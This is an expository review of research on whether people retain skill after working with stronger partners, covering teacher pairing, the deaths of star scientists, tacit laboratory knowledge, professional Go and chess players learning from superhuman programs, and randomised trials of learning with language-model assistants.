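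By the end of the year, pupils of the weaker teachers scored 0.12 standard deviations higher in mathematics and reading than pupils of comparable teachers in the other schools. That is roughly the difference between having a median teacher and one from the bottom quarter. Since only 61 per cent of the weaker teachers took part as planned, the effect on those who did was probably nearer 0.20. The stronger teachers' pupils did no worse as a result.

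The researchers then tested whether the teachers had acquired skills or had only worked harder or borrowed lesson plans. If teachers had acquired skills, those whose partners were strong in their weak areas should have gained more, and they did. Their classroom scores also rose by 0.27 standard deviations on the weak skills where the partner was strong, but much less, if at all, on their other weak skills. Principals who knew about the programme may have scored participants generously, but that would explain this pattern only if they were more generous on the skills where the partner was strong.

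The other explanations fit the evidence less well. If weaker teachers worked harder because a much better colleague was watching, those furthest behind their partners in performance should have improved most, but the estimates pointed slightly in the opposite direction. If the benefit came from shared lesson plans, it should have been larger when both teachers taught the same subject or age group, but any such difference was small. Both comparisons are imprecise, so Papay and colleagues conclude only that growth in skill explains part of the gain, and perhaps much of it.

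The data show no sign that a partner who was far ahead overall helped more than one who was slightly ahead. Improvement depended on whether the partner was good at the particular things the learner did badly.

It is less certain that the teachers kept their gains. In the following year, with new pupils, the estimated benefit was 0.25 standard deviations, twice as large as before, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. By then, 40 of the original 136 teachers had dropped out of the data. The schools also kept pairing teachers that year, although the program picked only two of the same people as weaker partners again. When Papay and colleagues (2020) published the experiment in a journal, they repeated the first-year gain in the abstract but left out the claim that it had lasted.

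Other research on teachers suggests that such gains last. Papay and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Jackson and Bruegmann, who found that a teacher's pupils made more progress after a better teacher joined the same grade, and that the improvement persisted when the two no longer taught together. The effect was only 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations, probably because teachers in the same grade don't have to discuss anything with each other. Taylor and Tyler (2012) studied experienced teachers who received feedback from excellent ones. The experienced teachers' pupils gained 0.05 standard deviations during the year of feedback and 0.10 in the years after it. Teachers may work harder while they are observed, but that doesn't easily explain a gain that grew after the feedback ended.

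### After a leading scientist dies

Economists can't randomly assign scientists to brilliant colleagues for a whole career, so they have looked for events that change a scientist's colleagues for reasons unrelated to the scientist's own work. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identified 112 scientists, from a list of 10,349 eminent American life scientists, who died unexpectedly while still active in research. It followed more than 5,000 of their coauthors at medical schools and compared most of them with similar scientists whose eminent coauthors were still alive.

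The researchers adjusted for quality by giving more weight to papers in widely cited journals. On that measure, the coauthors' output fell by about 8 per cent after the death, or by about 5 per cent counting only papers written without the star. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and their output never recovered. Grief would probably have caused a sharp fall at first and then a gradual recovery.

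Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the whole explanation is that research teams lost somebody with skills they needed. On average, more than nine years had passed since the coauthor and the star last published together, so most of these pairs had no joint project for the death to interrupt. If this were the main cause, close and recent collaborators should have suffered much more than the rest, but the differences were small and could have been due to chance. A team should also be able to replace a missing skill eventually, which doesn't fit with a permanent loss.

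Azoulay and colleagues infer that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. Coauthors whose own papers had most in common with the star's lost significantly more, while working at the same institution made no clear difference. Coauthors of the most heavily cited stars also seemed to lose more. The researchers also tested whether the coauthors had lost a friend who helped them get money and attention. They found no sign that losses were larger when the star had sat on committees that award research grants or had been especially well funded. Former trainees, who might have relied on the star as a patron, did not lose more than others. The researchers call their case circumstantial and say they couldn't rule out the star's influence over journal editors.

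In *Reconceptualizing Stars* (2012), Alexander Oettl used the acknowledgements in immunology papers to identify scientists who helped their colleagues. He found that when a helpful scientist died, their coauthors produced lower-quality papers. The deaths of productive but unhelpful scientists had no such effect. Criticism and advice mattered more than help with materials or technical work.

Even if ideas are the cause, a fall in output does not show that the coauthors had absorbed the star's insights. If they had learned everything the star could teach, they should have carried on without much loss. The steady decline suggests that they had been relying on the star for new ideas, and Azoulay and colleagues think the delay may be the time it took to use up the last ones. In the terms used earlier for machines, this is an effect *with* the star. Coauthors may also have learned a great deal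 that they kept, but finding out would require comparing them with similar scientists who had never worked with a star. The researchers say they can think of no experiment that would provide the equivalent for a whole field.

The gap in ability was also fairly modest. When the star died, the average coauthor had published 88 papers, compared with 140 for the average star, and many coauthors were eminent themselves.

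A field may not suffer when it loses a star. In a follow-up, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that after a star died, scientists who had never worked with the star published more in the star's area, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. A dominant figure can apparently give colleagues ideas while discouraging outsiders from bringing in different ones.

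### Students, colleagues and new recruits

Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger loss, the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome academics, which began in 1933. Some German departments lost many of their best scientists and others lost nobody. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger found that doctoral students in mathematics were less likely to publish their dissertations in a top journal, and less likely to become full professors, if their department had lost leading professors. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he looked at established physicists, chemists and mathematicians who had kept their posts. They published about as much as similar scientists in departments that had lost nobody, even when the people dismissed had been outstanding.

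The students' results measure retained gain more closely than the results from the sudden deaths do, because they compare people who trained under strong professors with people who did not, and follow them into careers in which they worked alone or with others. But students who lost an eminent professor also lost the professor's recommendations and knowledge of who was hiring, which could have helped them get a chair without any transfer of insight. Publishing a good dissertation depends less on such help, so it is better evidence of learning than getting a chair.

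Students and established scientists may differ because students have more to learn and spend years being taught. An established physicist might rarely discuss research with the colleague in the next office. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2014), in *Why Stars Matter*, studied 255 evolutionary biology departments between 1980 and 2008 to see what happened when one hired a star. They found that the average across a department can hide large differences between colleagues.

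The scientists already in the department published no more on average after the star arrived. But those who worked on related subjects increased their output by 49 per cent, and the others' output seemed to fall slightly. This would explain why Waldinger found no effect on whole departments, while Azoulay found an effect on coauthors, particularly those whose work most resembled the star's.

The departments' output, excluding the star's own papers, rose by 48 per cent. Much of this came from hiring, because the scientists who joined after the star had publication records 68 per cent stronger, on the researchers' measure, than those who had joined before. The main change was that better people had applied for jobs, though an outsider who saw the department flourish might assume that everyone was learning from the star.

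Stars do not choose departments at random, and a department with new money might hire a star and improve for other reasons. Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that the departments were improving before the star arrived, and the results held up when they allowed for changes elsewhere in the university. They accept that none of their checks is conclusive. They also found that collaboration with the star explained most of the rise among existing colleagues. We would expect this if the star was passing on ideas, but also if the colleagues were adding their names to papers that the star had mostly thought out.

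Some of the benefit of a strong colleague comes from access to other people's knowledge. In *Stars and Brokers* (2022), Myra Mohnen also studied sudden deaths, but among medical scientists in general. She found that how much colleagues lost depended on the dead scientist's place in the network of coauthors as well as on eminence. They lost more when the scientist had connected them with knowledge they could not easily reach otherwise. A colleague who knows whom to ask can therefore be very valuable even if she passes on no insights of her own.

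These studies suggest that working on similar things helps, but a partner who knows exactly the same things would have nothing to teach. Bart Nooteboom and colleagues compared alliances between large firms in *Optimal Cognitive Distance and Absorptive Capacity* (2007). Judging by their patents, the firms innovated most when their partners' expertise was moderately different from their own. Nooteboom and colleagues explain that more distant partners offer more that is new but are harder to understand. This resembles Vygotsky's idea of help within reach, although a firm, unlike a single learner, can hire someone who understands the partner.

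None of this shows whether learners can use what they have learned on a new problem. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi came closest in *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields* (2020), which traced nearly 40,000 scientists and their mentors. They compared students whose mentors later won major prizes with students whose mentors had similar records at the time but never won. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win prizes or reach comparable eminence. The most successful students worked on their own topics and wrote few papers with their mentors. If they had learned only the results and techniques of their mentors' subjects, they should have done best by staying in those subjects, so they may have learned something more general, such as how to recognise a good question. But the students and mentors had chosen each other, and an independent student might have succeeded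 under any mentor. A mentor who becomes famous can also help former students get noticed.

### Lasers, sapphires and tacit knowledge

One reason to work beside a stronger colleague is that some of what she knows never gets into print. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. The usual examples are physical skills like riding a bicycle, but the sociologist Harry Collins also found tacit knowledge in physics laboratories.

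In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins followed British scientists who were trying to build a TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the first one in 1970, and published descriptions soon followed. The scientists were competent, and some had built other lasers. Yet Collins found nobody who had got a TEA laser working from written sources alone. Every successful laboratory had been in personal contact with people who had already built one. Talking to a well-informed middleman who had never built one was not enough, and even contact with a successful builder did not guarantee success.

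The trouble often came from details that nobody had thought to mention. A circuit diagram, for example, shows that a wire joins two parts but not how long the wire is, and some of the connections in this laser had to be short. Collins later described how scientists who copied the layout of a working machine could get the lengths right without knowing that they mattered. Like the people who sped up the rolling wheel, they had something that worked but did not fully know why.

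Scientists were also competing with one another, and some answered visitors' questions truthfully while volunteering as little as possible. So the failures do not show that all the missing knowledge was impossible to write down. In later work Collins separated several reasons why knowledge stays unspoken. People may keep it secret, may not realise the other person lacks it, or may not know that they are doing anything important. Some of it, like the length of a wire, would be easy to write down once someone noticed it. A visit helps because the learner can see things the expert would never have thought to mention, as with the surgeons teaching their emergency operation.

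The delay can be very long. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins describes physicists in Moscow who measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after it is set ringing. Western laboratories could not match their readings for about 20 years, and some people doubted the readings. A group in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after physicists from the two laboratories had worked together. Among other things, the Glasgow physicists saw how a Moscow physicist greased the fine thread that held the crystal, sometimes by drawing it across the bridge of his nose to leave a very thin film. Anyone who watched could copy this in a moment, but would still need some practice to tell when the thread had too much grease.

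## Go and chess players after superhuman programs

Go and chess provide the longest record of people learning from machines that no human can beat. The record is also unusually complete, because collectors keep every move of every major game. Since 2017, professional Go players have studied with programs that show them excellent moves but never explain them, whereas the Glasgow physicists could ask a colleague from Moscow, in person, about the grease on the thread.

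In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Lee and other experts had expected him to win all five.

AlphaGo's most famous move came in the second game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints an interview with David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team. He recalls that players learn from a very young age to play a "shoulder hit" only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played one on the fifth. Some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Silver also says that AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned by playing against itself, rediscovered the standard corner sequences (joseki) that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped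 some in favour of its own. According to Silver, human players studied the new sequences, which are now normal in top-level Go.

Silver is not a neutral source, and players can adopt a machine's moves without understanding the ideas behind them. Two large studies of game records show how much the players improved and give some evidence of what they learned.

### Seventy-one years of moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move with KataGo, another program that plays better than any human, by comparing the player's estimated chance of winning after that move with the chance after the move KataGo would have chosen. If KataGo's move gave a 54 per cent chance and the player's gave 51 per cent, the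 player's move scored 97 out of 100. The researchers looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, where earlier work suggested most of the learning had taken place.

The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the appearance of similar programs in 2016 and 2017. Play in the first ten moves, though, seems to have improved slightly in the 1980s and then declined again. Shin and colleagues suggest that players may have found better openings and abandoned them because they couldn't tell how good the openings were, which a stronger partner could have told them.

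Professionals are not allowed to use programs during a match, so the improvement is in their unassisted play. That makes it closer to retained gain, but there is no comparison group of professionals who never had access to a program. Something else could have caused the improvement, though the timing would then be a strange coincidence.

### How much of the gap closed

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured the improvement more directly. They took the first 30 moves of each of 24,973 major games between 2015 and 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals. The turning point in their study is February 2017, when an update made Leela the first publicly available program to play better than the best humans. They scored the moves with its successor, Leela Zero.

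Before the update, the average opening move lowered a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice. Afterwards the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, so players had closed about 30 per cent of the gap. They were still improving when the data ended, at about 17 times the earlier rate.

The remaining 70 per cent is still enough to decide most games. Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves. Against an opponent that never made a mistake, those 15 moves would have lowered a professional's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points before 2017 and about 26 afterwards. This is a rough calculation, since a player who is already losing has less left to lose. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, the best humans were rated around 3,800 and the new programs far above 4,000. Choi and colleagues conclude that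 even top professionals have no chance of winning. They compared all the players with a single version of Leela Zero from May 2020, so their figures can't show whether people kept up with newer programs.

If Leela Zero rated some moves wrongly, a player who copied its choices would get a better score from it without playing better. But Shin and colleagues found a similar rise using a different program, and some of the evidence comes from games between people. Players under 27 improved more than older ones, by about 0.2 to 0.27 points a move, and their share of wins against older players rose from 53.1 per cent in 2015 and 2016 to 58.5 per cent in the next three years. After adjustment for rank and other differences, the increase was 2.4 percentage points.

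Choi and colleagues had no data on who used the programs or how much, so they used age and country as rough proxies. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower. The programs helped players of every standard, the best nearly as much as the weakest. The weakest fifth reduced their losses by up to 49 per cent and the top tenth by up to 45 per cent. Serious errors, meaning moves that lowered a player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points, became about a third less common.

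Most of the benefit came early in the game. The younger players' extra improvement averaged 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180, which suggests that about two-thirds of the total came in the first 30. Choi and colleagues think this is because a nearly empty board offers the most choices and is the hardest to judge, so players have the most to learn from a program then. But positions also recur most often in the opening, so a good memory helps most there.

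### Moves or reasons

A modern Go program shows three to five promising moves, the chance of winning after each, and the five to ten moves likely to follow, but it does not explain why a move is good. Shin Jin-seo, who was ranked first in the world in 2020, told interviewers that he learns by trying to make sense of these percentages. He said that players used to replay a finished game together and argue about which move had lost it, but that this is now almost meaningless because the program shows where the winning chance fell.

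A player could skip that work and memorise the program's moves. Choi and colleagues found that professionals increasingly played the move the program ranked first. Among younger players, the extra rise in agreement was largest for the top-ranked move and smaller for the top three or top five. This is good evidence that the improvement came from the programs, but we would also expect it if players were memorising the top-ranked moves.

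Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. About 40 per cent of moves matched KataGo's first choice. If players had only memorised the best moves, the other 60 per cent should not have improved, but they did. They also looked at positions that nobody could have memorised. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had departed from every earlier game in the collection, yet play still improved between moves 21 and 50. Players also replied better to opponents who had just strayed from the program's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

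They also studied the first move in each game that made the sequence unlike any earlier one. As the collection of past games grew, this move tended to come later, but after 2016 it suddenly began to come earlier. Before the programs arrived, these new moves were on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards they were only about 0.1 points worse, so players had become much better at playing new moves. Copying moves seen on a screen at home does not seem to explain this. The researchers added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the collection, dated just before the change so that copied moves would no longer count as new, and the result hardly changed.

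The researchers conclude that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, which seems right. But a position that is new as a whole can still contain a familiar corner, where a player could use a memorised joseki, or corner sequence. A player might also memorise the program's second choice, or prepare a surprise in a position that the program would never reach when playing itself. The tests don't exclude any of these possibilities.

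A player can also learn a general rule, which is more than a memorised move but less than an understanding of the reason behind it. Someone who learns that a shoulder hit can work on the fifth line can apply the rule in many new positions, but she may not know why it works or when it won't. Such rules would improve moves in unfamiliar positions, which is the improvement the game records show. Because the records contain only moves, they can't show how well the players understood them.

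### Partners for practice

Choi and colleagues found no similar improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program with an Elo rating just below 2,000. Having more chances to play against a computer apparently didn't help professionals if the computer was much weaker than they were.

Weaker machines did help some chess players. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied the chess computers that went on sale in the late 1970s, long before machines could beat the best humans. According to INSEAD Knowledge, these computers became popular in the West but were unavailable in the Soviet Union because of a microchip shortage. This gave the researchers a comparison that the Go studies lack. Using records of more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games, they found that access to the computers improved people's play.

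They attribute the improvement mainly to practice, because good human opponents were scarce and a computer was always available. But people who trained against computers didn't meet the peculiar mistakes that human opponents make. According to Choi and colleagues, the computers also helped only players who were weaker than they were. In both chess and Go, then, programs helped people who played worse than the programs did. The results differ for the best players, who gained nothing from the early chess computers but a great deal from the later Go programs.

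The chess result also may not show that players gained insight from the programs, because having an opponent always available can improve someone's play without teaching them any particular idea.

### Looking for ideas inside AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, for concepts that people don't use. They then tried to teach these concepts to four of the world's best chess players.

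AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and judges positions, with a search through possible continuations. The network turns each position into lists of numbers, one for each layer. In the layer where the researchers did most of their work, the list has 16,384 entries. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a set of weights, one for each entry. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

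To find the weights, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected. Suppose the list had only three entries, and the chosen line led to (5, 2, 7) while a rejected one led to (1, 2, 8). The weights (1, 0, 0) would give the chosen line a score of 5 and the rejected one a score of 1, so the first entry might reflect why AlphaZero chose that line. The researchers required the chosen line to score at least as high as the rejected ones at every step, and kept the weights as small as possible overall, which makes most of them zero. They also reversed the comparison to find things AlphaZero avoided.

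The method worked fairly well on concepts people already have. On positions it had not used to set the weights, it was about 99 per cent accurate at identifying which pieces were present, 92 per cent accurate on a standard set of strategic themes, and 76 per cent accurate on concepts programmers had built into the chess engine Stockfish. When the researchers pushed the network's internal numbers in the direction of a strategic theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme. This suggests that AlphaZero uses the directions when it chooses moves.

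To find concepts likely to be advanced, they searched only positions where AlphaZero played differently from a slightly weaker, earlier version. They then filtered the results twice.

The first filter tested whether each concept could be taught. For each one, the researchers took a much earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions. They trained this student on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on unseen ones. A concept passed only if this training improved the student's play more than training on random positions did, and 97.6 per cent of the candidates failed. The procedure resembles teaching as theorists describe it, in which a teacher chooses examples to single out one idea. But the student network was built in the same way as its teacher, and a person might be unable to represent something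 that it learned easily.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 after both filters. Novelty here is a statistical property of a list of numbers, so it doesn't prove that no human player has had the idea.

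### Four grandmasters

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Following Vygotsky, Schut and colleagues chose such strong players partly because they hoped the concepts would lie just beyond what the players could do alone.

Each player first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, with four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The player then saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's preferred continuation and some alternatives, but no explanation in words. Finally, the player tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers reported the scores as percentages without saying whose they were, and the percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

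| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The four players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards, still fewer than half. All four improved, though one solved only one more puzzle than before.

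One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked a pawn to advance and drive it away, and then put it on the natural square. The seemingly wasted move left the enemy king with a weaker shelter, so several moves later AlphaZero could give up its queen and still stand better. The grandmaster called the idea clever and explained in writing what the pawn's advance had changed. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept and two of the four new ones afterward.

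Another concept involved taking space on the board instead of winning back a lost pawn. In an early puzzle, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move but not all the ideas behind it. In a later puzzle, the same player rejected AlphaZero's pawn move because the opponent could reply by defending their extra material with a rook. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there and played the move anyway. Schut and colleagues accept that this grandmaster probably did not learn the concept.

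The experiment had no control group, so the players may have improved only because the second set of puzzles was easier. The researchers admit that difficulty varied. The players may also have learned something less specific than a concept. A grandmaster who has seen a dozen solutions that break the usual rules of good chess might reasonably start to distrust the obvious move. The researchers could have tested this by showing some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and checking whether they improved as much. They made this comparison for the student network, but not for the grandmasters. In the 2025 journal version, Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and describe the result as a proof of concept.

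*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger's post on Lichess, raises another doubt. Strong players often know an idea and see that it might apply, but reject the right move because they overlook something several moves later. The queen sacrifice works only if one pawn stands one square further forward. A grandmaster who misses it may understand provocation and weak kings very well, and merely calculate less accurately than AlphaZero. Seeing the solution would then give the player neither a new concept nor AlphaZero's ability to calculate.

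It is also unclear how well the players could have explained the concepts to anyone else. They wrote sensible comments on particular positions, but nobody asked them to define a concept or teach it to another player, so the study has no result on the explanation test. The concepts have no names, and Schut and colleagues described them by looking at the puzzles and at how each direction related to familiar themes such as space and recapturing. They noticed that in the final puzzles, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

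The researchers suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in the weight it gives to different factors. It puts less weight on material, for example, and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. If so, the grandmasters may have learned to give different weights to ideas they already had. This new weighting would still be worth learning, and it would be easier to transfer than an idea with no human counterpart.

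Such ideas may exist somewhere in these programs. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but usually only 50 to 65 per cent in a layer close to the final decision. The network may store the same concepts there in a form that is harder to detect, so this is only a hint that it represents chess positions in ways people don't.

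### Passing on a machine's discovery

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether people can pass a machine's strategy on to others, a question the grandmaster study left out. Their 1,155 participants played a game in which they moved between 12 positions joined by links, each worth between −50 and 400 points. Players made ten moves and could see only the links leading from their current position.

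Most people took the best link available each time, which could earn at most 2,000 points. The better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400. Three losses and seven such gains come to 2,650. None of the 195 people in the first generation discovered this strategy, but a small neural network that could see no further ahead learned it in about five minutes of training.

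The researchers set up 30 populations with five generations of eight players each. In half of them, three of the first-generation players were machines, and all the other players were people. Later players saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. They watched replays of four games, copied the moves and tried each game themselves, then played new games alone for the next generation to watch.

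In the generation after the machines, 90 per cent of players chose a machine to learn from. Nine of the 15 populations that had started with machines kept the strategy to the end. This is a fairly generous count, since it includes any population whose best players used the strategy in every generation. In the populations without machines, only one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. The average advantage over populations without machines shrank from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to 229 in the fourth.

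The learners pass the test of retained gain because they scored higher alone on networks they hadn't seen before, although the task was always the same. The experiment also gives better evidence that people could explain what they learned than the Go records or the chess study could. In each generation, about 30 to 50 per cent of people in the populations with machines wrote that one should deliberately accept losses. No later player saw these notes, so the strategy spread by demonstration, and the experiment doesn't show whether the written reason would have been enough to teach it.

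*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), an earlier experiment on a planning task, found that a machine's strategy faded as people passed it along. The later experiment gave good strategies a better chance of surviving by letting learners see scores and choose whom to copy. In the researchers' simulations, the benefit of adding machines disappeared when learners chose whom to copy at random. Choosing a good performer to copy also allowed the harder sorting method to survive in the human chains.

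The researchers had to adjust the difficulty of the task carefully to get this result. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help from machines, while strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too hard to learn and pass on. The strategy in the final version was very hard for people to find but takes only a sentence to state. Many things that machines do well are not as easy to state. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can. Scientists use its predictions but have not yet gained new intuitions from it about how proteins fold.

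## Trials of what people retain from language-model help

Go programs show good moves but give no reasons for them. A language model can explain its reasons in ordinary words, answer follow-up questions and try again when an explanation fails, so it ought to be a much better teacher, but it can also do the learner's whole task in a few seconds. Several research groups have now run randomised trials that test people without the assistant after they have used it. The results range from clear losses to clear gains.

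### School mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports the best-known loss in learning, from an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The experiment covered about 15 per cent of the mathematics curriculum, and teachers had already taught this material in class. In each session, students first worked through practice problems with their notes and textbook. One randomly chosen group also had GPT Base, a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. A second group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. A third group had no AI. All the students then took an exam alone, without AI, notes or textbooks.

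During practice, students with GPT Base did 48 per cent better than students without AI, and students with GPT Tutor did 127 per cent better. On the exam, which everyone took without AI, the GPT Base students scored 17 per cent lower than the students who had practised without AI, and the GPT Tutor students scored about the same as that group.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, offers an explanation. Students with GPT Base often asked for the solution and copied it, whereas those with GPT Tutor more often asked for help or tried their own answer. The GPT Base students didn't notice that they had learned less, much like people who overrate their understanding after looking something up.

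Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) got a better result with undergraduates learning physics. The students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class, in which students work on problems instead of only listening. Active learning is a demanding comparison, which strengthens the case for the tutor. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes the experiment as a randomised crossover, in which the same students try both kinds of teaching. However, the students could choose how long to spend with the tutor. Kestin and colleagues also measured the gains immediately, so the result doesn't show how much the students would have remembered a month later.

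### A new topic in 35 minutes

Students can also gain from an ordinary chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write a 500-word essay on it. The researchers used two computer rooms in each time slot and randomly chose one where students could use AI. Students in that room had ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o, and about 70 per cent of them used AI. Students in the other room could only read and search the web.

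Everyone then took a short test without any resources. Students in the rooms without AI averaged 56 per cent, and those with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. On an unannounced second test a week later, students who had worked without AI averaged 50 per cent, and the others scored 3.9 points higher. The advantage was 0.28 standard deviations at first and 0.21 after a week. If AI had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one after a week would occur about 7 times in 100.

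The first result has a different weakness. Some students broke the rules during the test, more of them in the rooms with AI. When Contractor and Reyes left out everyone who admitted to this, the advantage fell from 0.28 to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the result from that test is probably more trustworthy, though it is smaller and less precise.

In the later session, students also wrote a second essay without any help, on the same topic but answering a different question. Graders scored the essays without knowing which students had been given AI. The AI group's essays scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, though this too could be chance. The essay resembles the explanation test because a student might have to explain what stops carbon capture from spreading and argue which obstacle matters most, but nobody checked whether a reader learned anything from it.

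According to the chat logs, 61 per cent of the students who used the assistant mainly had it explain things, 9 per cent had it do the writing, and 27 per cent did both. Students who had it do the writing scored 1.5 standard deviations above students without AI on their first essays. A week later, when they wrote unaided, they scored slightly below the students without AI. Only six or seven students can have been in this group, so the size of the drop means little, but one would expect a drop among people who had not written their first essays themselves.

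### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Professional programmers lost more from AI help than the Turkish students did. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it, and half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution on request. The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

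Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They had to find errors, say what a piece of code does and explain the ideas behind the library, so remembering code would have helped little. Programmers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (about 15 percentage points, or 0.74 standard deviations). They finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some had spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

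The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI made more mistakes during the tasks and had to correct them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this taught them to recognise the mistakes later.

Quiz scores varied widely among the programmers with the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of these programmers by how they had used it. Twelve relied on it to write most of the code, or to find and fix their errors, and they averaged about 33 per cent on the quiz. The other twelve averaged about 69 per cent, at least as high as the average for the group without AI. Seven of these asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and three asked for code and an explanation together. The remaining two had the assistant write the code first, then questioned it until they understood the result. They scored highest, at 86 per cent, but two people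 are too few to show that their method works best.

The programmers chose these methods themselves, and those curious enough to ask for reasons might have scored well anyway. Anthropic acknowledges in its account that the study doesn't show the methods caused the scores.

### Fractions and giving up

Even adults doing arithmetic they learned at school can do worse on their own after a few minutes with an AI assistant. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with a total of 1,222 people. Some could use GPT-5 while they worked, and it was preloaded with the correct solution, so they could type "answer?" and get it. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and these participants had to do three more problems alone.

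The first experiment probably exaggerated the harm, because Liu and colleagues dropped people who couldn't solve at least three of the practice problems, and weak participants with AI could pass by copying. The second experiment screened people with a test beforehand instead. People who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the others solved 77 per cent, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations among 585 people. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent among 168 people. Those who had used AI also skipped more of the final reading questions, 8 per cent against 1 per cent. In the second experiment, which used fractions, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

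Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to instant answers, which makes unaided work feel slower and harder. This is plausible, particularly because participants were paid the same whether they solved a problem or skipped it. Ten minutes with a chatbot can't have made anyone forget fractions, but the people without AI had just practised on eleven similar problems, while many of the others had asked the chatbot instead. The experiment can't easily separate weaker motivation from lack of practice, and because the test came immediately, nobody knows whether the effect lasted even a few hours.

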